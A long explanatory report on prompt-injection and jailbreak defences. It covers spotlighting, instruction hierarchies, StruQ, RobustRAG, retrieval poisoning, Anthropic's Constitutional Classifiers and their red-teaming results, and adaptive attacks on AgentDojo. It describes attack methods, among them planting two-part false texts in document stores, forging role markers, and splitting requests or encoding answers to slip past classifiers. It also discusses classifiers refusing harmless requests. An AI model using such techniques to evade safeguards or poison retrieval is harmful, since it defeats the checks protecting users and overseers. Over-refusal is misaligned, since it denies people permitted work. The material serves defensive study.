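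Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language tests, but encoding did, because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

An attacker who learns the marker can imitate it, so the recommendation is to use a new random marker for each request instead of a plain delimiter. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>. For five characters from a set of thirty, that is one in 24.3 million. A random marker makes the boundary hard to forge, but an attack can still succeed without forgery if the model obeys the text inside the boundary.

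The system prompt explains what the mark means, but the model applies that explanation only as reliably as it follows other instructions, and the marked text may contradict it. Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers one explanation, based on a version in which the application inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction. If so, spotlighting disrupts particular strings more than it helps the model recognize where data begins, and its effectiveness may vary with the language of the attack.

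### Repeating the task after the document

The position of an injected instruction also matters. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, planted instructions at the beginning, middle and end of documents, and those at the end succeeded most often. The researchers suggest that models learn to give the last instruction extra weight because most instructions in the training data come at the end of a text.

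An application can exploit this habit by putting the user's task after the document. In the same tests, GPT-4 followed planted instructions in 39 per cent of summarising tasks, where no user instruction came after the document. The rate was 15 to 35 per cent for questions about emails, web pages and tables, where the question came last. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

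In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison by attacking Llama-7B, a small open model, with text that imitated the end of the model's answer and the start of a new request.

| Addition to the prompt | Attack success rate per test item |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Delimiters around the data | 85% |
| Warning before the data | 83% |
| Worked example of ignoring a planted instruction | 48% |
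| Reminder of the task after the data | 39% |

The reminder helped most, but the attack still succeeded about two times in five. Delimiters helped far less here than in Hines and colleagues' tests, probably because this attack copied the prompt's layout, while theirs was just a command.

Yi and colleagues tried a related arrangement. They put the document in an earlier turn of the conversation and the user's task in the current one, with a warning not to follow instructions in the document. This reduced the overall success rate of attacks on GPT-4 from 31 to 21 per cent. Both arrangements rely on the model's tendency to favour recent instructions, which a persuasive document can still overcome.

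### Training a hierarchy of instructions

A developer who can change the model can train it to rank instructions by source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They used the usual order of priority, with system messages first, then user messages, then tool results, and placed the model's own output between the last two.

A model has to learn to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones, and to ignore or refuse those that conflict with them. If it ignored everything below the system prompt, it would be useless because it would ignore its users. For example, a car dealer's assistant should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

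To teach a model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split compound requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer the whole request. To teach it to ignore conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as it would have without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, they trained a second model to plant confusing instructions in the search results, then trained the first model to answer as if those instructions weren't there.

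The training improved resistance by up to 63 per cent in the main tests, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including instructions planted in the results of tools other than a browser. Only describing the hierarchy in the system prompt was much less effective. But the trained model did worse on harmless questions about its system prompt and on harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues concluded that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

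The ranking is still a learned tendency, and it can be unclear whether an instruction conflicts with the user's wishes. Wallace and colleagues avoided this difficulty for web pages and tool results by treating every instruction in them as hostile. That works when the user wants a basketball score. But if the user asks an agent to install a program using the steps in a document, the agent has to follow some of the document's instructions.

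*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and accounts for how serious each violation is. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data reinforces the hierarchy even when nobody designs it to, because it contains so many conversations in which the assistant follows the system prompt. This creates a new weakness, because the model gives a stranger's text more influence if the application labels it as a system or user message. Researchers have also used forged role markers to make tool results look more privileged than they are. The surrounding software therefore has to attach the labels correctly.

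### Structured queries

Chen and colleagues' StruQ system combines markers that an attacker cannot forge with a model trained to follow only the instructions they mark as such. The developer submits the instruction and the data separately, and a front end in ordinary code joins them with the markers, which the model reads as special tokens reserved for this purpose. The front end deletes any copy of these markers from the data and repeats this until none remain, because removing one marker can join the two halves of another.

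The model must learn to follow only the instructions in the instruction part of its input. Chen and colleagues started with base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They left half of the training examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added a second instruction to the data, and in the remaining quarter they also put a fake answer and fake markers before the added instruction. They did not change examples that had no data. The correct response always answered the original instruction. The added instructions came from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model could not distinguish them by style and had to rely on position.

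Yi and colleagues had also trained models to ignore instructions between special tokens. On their own benchmark, this lowered the attack success rate for Vicuna-7B, another small open model, from 12.4 to 0.5 per cent. But when Chen and colleagues reproduced the method, one simple attack from their test set succeeded 54 per cent of the time. They suspect the model had learned to ignore only the kind of instruction that Yi and colleagues planted. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they used the original code and training data.

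On Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, StruQ lowered the success rate of every handwritten attack from as high as 96 per cent to 2 per cent or less, with little effect on answer quality. An automated attack that optimised its text against the Llama model still succeeded 58 per cent of the time.

StruQ's front end guarantees that the data cannot contain the reserved markers, whatever the attacker writes. The model must still learn through training to ignore instructions in the data, so the overall protection is probabilistic. StruQ also suits only programs in which a developer can separate instructions from data. Chen and colleagues doubt that people chatting with an assistant would want to label each part of their messages.

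### Answering from each passage separately

The methods described so far still give the model the document and the instruction in a single input. RobustRAG, proposed by Xiang and colleagues, also limits how many of the model's answers any one document can affect. The application sends the user's question to the model several times, each time with a different passage, and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage may corrupt the answer drawn from it, but the inputs for the other answers don't contain it.

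Suppose the question is which of four mountains is the highest, and the search returns ten passages, one of them poisoned. The model answers from each passage separately, and each answer counts as one vote. Six of the nine genuine passages lead it to answer "Everest", two lead it to answer "K2", and one gives no answer. Whatever the poisoned passage contains, it can add only one vote. The attacker's best option is to add that vote to K2, and Everest still wins by six votes to three. If the model had read all ten passages together, the poisoned one could have determined the answer.

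In general, let *k*′ be the number of poisoned passages, and let *a* and *b* be the votes for the winner and the runner-up among the genuine passages. The attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up, so the winner is safe if

*a* − *b* > *k*′

The table applies this rule to ten passages, with invented votes.

| Poisoned passages | Genuine votes: winner, runner-up, other or none | Genuine lead | Worst result | Guaranteed? |
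|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 2, 1 | 4 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 5, 2, 1 | 3 | 5 to 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 4 to 5 | No |
| 5 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 to 5 | No |

The last row shows that even unanimous genuine passages are not enough once the attacker controls half of the total.

Counting votes requires a fixed list of possible answers. For open questions, one version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest, without the passages. In the tests with short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least min(0.2*n*, 3) answers, where *n* is the number of passages that yielded an answer. If all ten passages yield an answer, the threshold is two, so RobustRAG discards a false name that appears in only one poisoned passage. If only five do, the threshold falls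 to one and RobustRAG keeps the false name. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when it reads the passages separately, so no passage can add more than one to a token's total.

Xiang and colleagues can prove that RobustRAG will answer some questions correctly whatever the attacker writes in a given number of passages, even if the attacker knows the whole system. With one poisoned passage in ten, they proved this for 69 to 71 per cent of multiple-choice questions and 26 to 38 per cent of short-answer questions. They used 100 questions from each collection and two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Ordinary retrieval had no such guarantee for any question. In trials, attacks succeeded up to 97 per cent of the time on short-answer questions with ordinary retrieval, and never more than 15 per cent of the time with RobustRAG.

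The proportion of guaranteed answers falls as the attacker controls more passages, and reaches zero at five out of ten. The guarantee also fails when too few genuine passages contain the answer. Calculating the guarantee requires clean passages and the correct answer, so testers can calculate it for a test set but not for a user's live question. RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

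RobustRAG is less suited to agents. If someone asks for a summary of one email, there are no other passages to outvote it. If the model could use tools while reading each passage, a poisoned passage could trigger an action before the vote. An agent would therefore also need permission limits enforced in code.

### Poisoning the document store

RobustRAG's guarantee assumes that most of the useful passages are genuine. An attacker can try to defeat that assumption by adding texts to the document store. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then plants texts meant to make the model give that answer.

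A planted text works only if the search retrieves it and the model then accepts its claim. To be retrieved, the text must have an embedding close to that of the question. Zou and colleagues wrote each text in two parts, one that resembles the question and one that states the falsehood as fact.

Researchers planted five texts for each question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones. PaLM 2, a Google model, then gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions, although the attacker could not read the store or query the model or the search system. In larger stores of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the rates were 99 and 91 per cent. The size of the store gave little protection because the search returned only five passages, of which an average of 4.8 were planted.

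Variants of the attack show that both conditions matter. Texts that only resembled the question took all five places in the search results, but the model gave the attacker's answer 3 per cent of the time. Texts that only stated the falsehood took about half the places and succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

Spotlighting, hierarchy training and StruQ aim to stop the model from obeying documents, but a false statement need not contain an instruction, and retrieval is useful only if the model relies on what documents say. In the same tests, planted falsehoods succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for planted instructions. Two other defences, paraphrasing and a check for statistically unusual text, did not stop the attack either.

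A majority vote would not help when nearly all the retrieved passages are planted. Retrieving ten passages instead of five would at best produce a tie if all five planted texts were among them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question. Such an attack is easier to carry out and harder to notice, and the paper reports better results than earlier attacks. RobustRAG can guarantee some answers when one of ten passages is planted, but in the 2024 tests it did so for only a minority of short answers.

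How easily an attacker can plant texts depends on who may write to the store. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents, and note that an insider could poison a company's private store. Restricting who may read a document does not help, since the attacker wants everyone to read the planted text. A company can enforce a fixed rule about who may add documents, but a store that draws on the open web takes in text from anyone who can publish a page.

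## How are safety classifiers built, and how did they fare in long red-teaming?

Unlike retrieval isolation, which deals with text that a third party wrote, safety classifiers more often face a hostile user, who can reword a request as many times as the provider allows. The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic developed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described its successor. Both teams worked mainly at Anthropic, which also paid the outside attackers, so most of the evidence comes from the company that makes the product.

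For models with dangerous knowledge of this kind, Anthropic requires safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it, which is less than a guarantee. The safeguards mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. A weapon takes many steps to make, and someone without training cannot tell which answers are correct, so an attack that works only occasionally is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. A real attacker could retry failed steps, so the true chance would be higher.

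### From written rules to training examples

The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. In the chemical-weapons version, purifying restricted chemicals is on the harmful list, while explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines are on the harmless one. Without the harmless list, the classifier refuses too much.

Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data with a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to help but not to refuse. This model wrote questions across all the categories, then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. Software then varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A further model used descriptions of known attack techniques to write new attacks,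 some of which ran over several turns of conversation. Finally, the team added harmless material from contractors to keep false positives down.

When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data, more kinds of variation and larger classifier models each generally improved detection. But synthetic questions may differ from what people actually ask, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data closer to production traffic could yield better classifiers.

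### Scoring an answer before it is finished

The 2025 system used two classifiers, both fine-tuned from ordinary language models. The input classifier received the whole prompt inside a template that described the task, and output its verdict as the next token. It was also trained to block requests for coded answers that nobody could understand without seeing the question.

The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so the application can stop the stream as soon as the score passes a threshold. Training it is awkward because each example has only one label, for the answer as a whole. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and let *p*<sub>*t*</sub> be the classifier's estimate, after *t* of the answer's *T* tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. Training minimises

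loss = λ · *L*<sub>text</sub> + Σ<sub>*t*=1…*T*</sub> BCE(*y*, *p*<sub>*t*</sub>)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. It equals −log *p*<sub>*t*</sub> for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*<sub>*t*</sub>) for a harmless one. *L*<sub>text</sub> is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. It keeps training stable, and λ sets its weight.

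An application that has cut off an answer cannot take the decision back. The highest score so far therefore matters more than the current one, and Sharma and colleagues found that training on this running maximum worked better. However, only the highest-scoring position in each example then contributes to learning, which can make training unstable. They solved this by moving gradually from one to the other:

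*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1 − ω) · σ(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>) + ω · max<sub>*s*≤*t*</sub> σ(*z*<sub>*s*</sub>)

Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub> is the classifier's raw score, or logit, and σ converts any number into a probability. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training.

Each of the two classifiers needs its own threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks in a set of jailbreaks while staying within fixed limits on false positives. For instance, the system could flag at most 5 per cent of single messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations.

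### The 2025 results come from different systems

The best-known result, that more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak, comes from a test of an early prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Participants sent in 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, although nine contained more than six such answers. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

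A later version, with smaller classifiers and rules that covered only chemical weapons, refused far less. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web summary of the work, reports that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the broader rules from the prototype, the false positive rate was about 1.74 per cent.

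The evidence for the later version's strength came from automated tests with thousands of synthetic jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the success rate per attempt from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The tests included some kinds of attack that were missing from the training data, but none of the attacks adapted to the defence.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a model guarded by safety classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 serious participants, who spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker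 would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them or investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

These campaigns also revealed weaknesses outside the classifiers. One report on the prototype looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its software was sending users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. Many of the most successful reports had instead exploited the grading, either by softening the question or by drawing out very long answers that earned points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

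Grading affects every figure of this kind. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) varied only the grader, using the same 3,600 model responses and rubric throughout. Small general-purpose models, which researchers often use as graders because they are cheap to run, agreed with leading models on only 67 to 83 per cent of the responses. Anthropic's grader had the narrower task of comparing each answer with a list of details from an unguarded model's answer, but that list still determines what counts as a break.

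Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against several set-ups, which shows roughly what each part contributed.

| Set-up | Attack success rate per prompt |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse harmful requests | about 14% |
| The same model with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so even a model that never refuses gave few harmful answers. At least for these prompts, the classifiers did much more to prevent harmful answers than the model's own training did.

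### Judging the answer together with the question

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that defeated the paired classifiers. In one, the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example with code words. The input classifier receives nothing obviously harmful, and the output classifier receives an answer that makes sense only to someone who has read the question.

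An exchange classifier scores the prompt and the answer together. It first checks the prompt alone, then rescores the conversation after each new batch of answer tokens. This helps against split requests because the model often has to reassemble the pieces in its answer, where the classifier can recognise them. It also helps against disguised answers, since the prompt often contains the information needed to decode them. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training for this, because their existing input classifier worked well when they gave it the whole exchange. The exchange classifier used about 50 per cent more compute than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer.

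Such attacks also tend to make the model worse at its task. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 per cent correctly in normal use, but 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that a patient attacker could find one that reduces accuracy even less.

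### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run a large classifier over all of them. A cascade starts with a cheap classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first stage costs *c*<sub>1</sub> per exchange, the second costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, and the first passes on a share *e* of the traffic, then

average cost = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *e* · *c*<sub>2</sub>

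In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to it. On average, the cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the large classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software as well, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

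A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check, but an attack that the first stage misses gets no second check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming.

In this arrangement the small classifier accounts for about 77 per cent of the total cost (0.33 out of 0.43) because it still reads everything, so any large saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

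### A probe on the model's activations

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the software normally discards after use. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as input. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a network holds at each layer, and only later to monitor safety.

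Cunningham and colleagues' probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p*<sub>*t*</sub> = σ(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *z*<sub>*t*</sub> = *W*<sup>⊤</sup>ψ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*

Here ψ<sub>*t*</sub> is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The probe worked best with activations from every layer. It adds almost no computation because the guarded model has already computed these activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

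To stop the probe from reacting to a single odd token, Cunningham and colleagues averaged its score over the latest *M* tokens during training:

*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub> = (*z*<sub>*t*</sub> + *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + … + *z*<sub>*t*−*M*+1</sub>) / *M*

They used a window of 16 tokens, which did better than much shorter or longer ones. In live use they replaced the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

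The other change deals with the problem of having one label for a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a perfectly harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph correctly. Cunningham and colleagues weighted the penalty at each token by how strongly the probe suspected harm there:

loss = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub> · BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>)), where *w*<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>*s*</sub>/τ)

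The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the most suspicious tokens. In an invented exchange with only three scored positions, the smoothed scores are −4, −4 and 3, where −4 means "almost certainly harmless" and 3 means "probably harmful". The third position receives 99.8 per cent of the weight.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weighting |
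|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange does turn harmful at the end, equal weights produce a large loss because the probe correctly rated the beginning harmless, while the weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the weighting triples the penalty for the false alarm. This suits a streaming filter, where one alarm is enough to end the answer.

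Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with text classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges from human red-teaming. They set every threshold to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat conversations. About 1.4 per cent of attacks succeeded against the probe. It beat the small text classifier from the first cascade and nearly matched the larger one, but it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

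Averaging the probe's score with the larger text classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers, probably because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked the attacks by each system's suspicion score, the probe's ranking correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings did with each other. An attack that gets a low score from one is therefore more likely to get a high score from the other. However, they measured this on saved attacks, and an attacker who knows about both parts can look for prompts that fool both.

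Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, goes further, claiming that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. The comparison on saved exchanges cannot show this, because nobody adapted those attacks to the probe. The red-teaming of the finished system is better evidence, since participants had to get past the probe and the classifier together.

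In the finished system the probe monitors every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange, and the software combines their logits:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a combined score of −0.25, so a strong classifier score for harmlessness can outweigh a moderate probe score for harm. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the large classifier. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the system needs on average about 0.055 times the compute of running the large classifier on every exchange, compared with 0.43 times for the first cascade. This agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.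 Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1 per cent of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### Did the new system become harder to break?

Cunningham and colleagues had outside red-teamers attack four systems in turn. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They divide the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found by the number of queries because the campaigns differed in size.

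| System | Guarded model | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Found per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
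| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the final system had been exactly as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 finds on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. Allowing for uncertainty in the oldest system's rate raises that chance to about 15 per cent. A single find in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the oldest system's measured rate.

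The evidence for exchange classification in general is somewhat better. The three newer systems all use it, and red-teamers made a total of 8 finds in 993,000 queries against them, less than half the old rate. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this favourable would occur about 4 or 5 per cent of the time. But there is hardly any evidence that the probe made the system more robust than the cascade before it. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would yield about 1.7 finds on average, and one or none nearly half the time. These calculations assume that each query has an independent chance of success. But one person may send thousands of related queries before making a single find, which makes chance differences between campaigns larger.

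The guarded model and the bounty terms also changed. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model matters little because the classifiers largely determine robustness, and the results from 2025 support them. The bounty terms may matter more. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet campaign. For the last two systems, it raised the maximum to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their grading lists, and gave them access that used no credits. Better guidance and higher rewards should make finds more frequent. Free access might lower the published rate, since participants may send more queries per idea when they don't have to spend credits.

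Discovery times don't clearly show which system is stronger either. The final system's one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this the highest minimum time for any of the four systems, but the fastest of thirteen discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong. The average for the two-stage cascade was 33 hours.

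Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on the definition and on which testers are counted. Four attacks on the oldest system and one on the exchange classifier elicited answers to all eight questions at half detail or better. No bounty participant did this against the cascade, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic states that no red-teamer has yet found one for the final system, but that statement relies on the strict test of all eight questions. Elsewhere the same paper describes a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of target questions, and the one high-risk vulnerability elicited answers to at least six of the eight.

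Anthropic's reported 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent for the final system, compares two different measures. The 2025 figure came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, and it measured extra refusals per conversation, while the newer one measures refused queries. The final system refused about a third less than the rebuilt older system in the table, but more than both of the systems in between. Its refusal rate is still low, at 500 in a million queries, and some of those refusals were presumably justified.

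### Other developers' tiers, and results since January 2026

OpenAI also uses two tiers for biological risks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe a fast first classifier that decides whether a text is about biology, and a more compute-intensive check that runs only when it is. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack instead. Detecting a topic is easier than detecting an attack, but a topic filter must send all harmless biology text, such as students' homework, to the second check, and a request disguised as something other than biology could probably get past it. OpenAI has not published red-teaming figures that can be directly compared with the table above.

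*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026) gives reason to doubt how long the new design will remain effective. One automated attack got 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier on three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models lost less than 5 per cent of their performance. Evading the classifier is a weaker test than the bounty's, which also graded the detail of each answer. But the result weakens the hope that an attack must badly degrade the model to get past the filter.

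In June 2026, Anthropic extended its classifiers to a much broader range of subjects with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building frontier models. When the cybersecurity classifiers detect a match, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The card describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

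SC Media reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public bounty, over an estimated 1,000 hours, produced two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks and no universal one. It also reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns and could go back a step whenever the system blocked it. The attacker succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.

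Classifiers that cover broader subjects such as cybersecurity raise more false alarms, because defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Anthropic sets its thresholds with a "safety margin", so that a request must look clearly safe to get through, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the weaker model took over in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to harmless users. It is also a share of sessions, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05 per cent of queries that the weapons classifiers refused.

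Fable 5's classifiers may have intervened more often than necessary. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that on one benchmark the classifiers intervened in 42 per cent of cases for Fable 5 but 5 per cent for its successor, Opus 5, with little change in measured resistance to attack. OpenAI's classifiers for Sol never intervened on the same benchmark. A benchmark of ordinary tasks cannot show whether Sol's classifiers are more precise or more permissive.

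Counting jailbreaks also gives a minor slip the same weight as a major breach. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to find and use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a similar scale for all developers. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the first version while it collects comments. Anthropic also keeps a bounty open for universal jailbreaks of its deployed classifiers, so people can attack the current version rather than one from an earlier campaign.

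## Do good scores on known attacks predict resistance to an attacker who adapts?

Anthropic's bounties let people change their attacks after every failure. Most published tests of other defences use a fixed set of attacks, or a general-purpose attack program not adjusted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined whether good results on such tests carry over to attackers who adapt. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Its adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

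### AgentDojo as a benchmark

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, which has become a common benchmark for agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has jobs for the agent, such as paying a bill, and goals for an attacker, such as sending money to a stranger. The benchmark pairs every job with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the office's 40 jobs and 6 attacker goals make 240 test cases. The four settings together have 97 jobs and 629 test cases.

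After each run, ordinary code checks whether the money left the account or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to using a language model as the judge, because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

In 2024 the generic attacks supplied with AgentDojo succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8 per cent when a detector was added. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark" and hoped researchers would add attacks designed for each new defence. But developers often reported results on the supplied attacks, which newer defences soon beat. *StepGuard* describes a more recent benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes some helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence cannot do well simply by making the agent ignore every instruction it finds.

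### What each attacker could observe

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. Each one repeatedly proposes a text, scores the result and uses the best attempts to write the next ones. The attackers differ in how they search and in how much they learn from each failure.

The gradient attacker, which had the most access, used the model's internal weights to calculate which small changes to a text would make the desired output more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on language models and used this one against a single defence.

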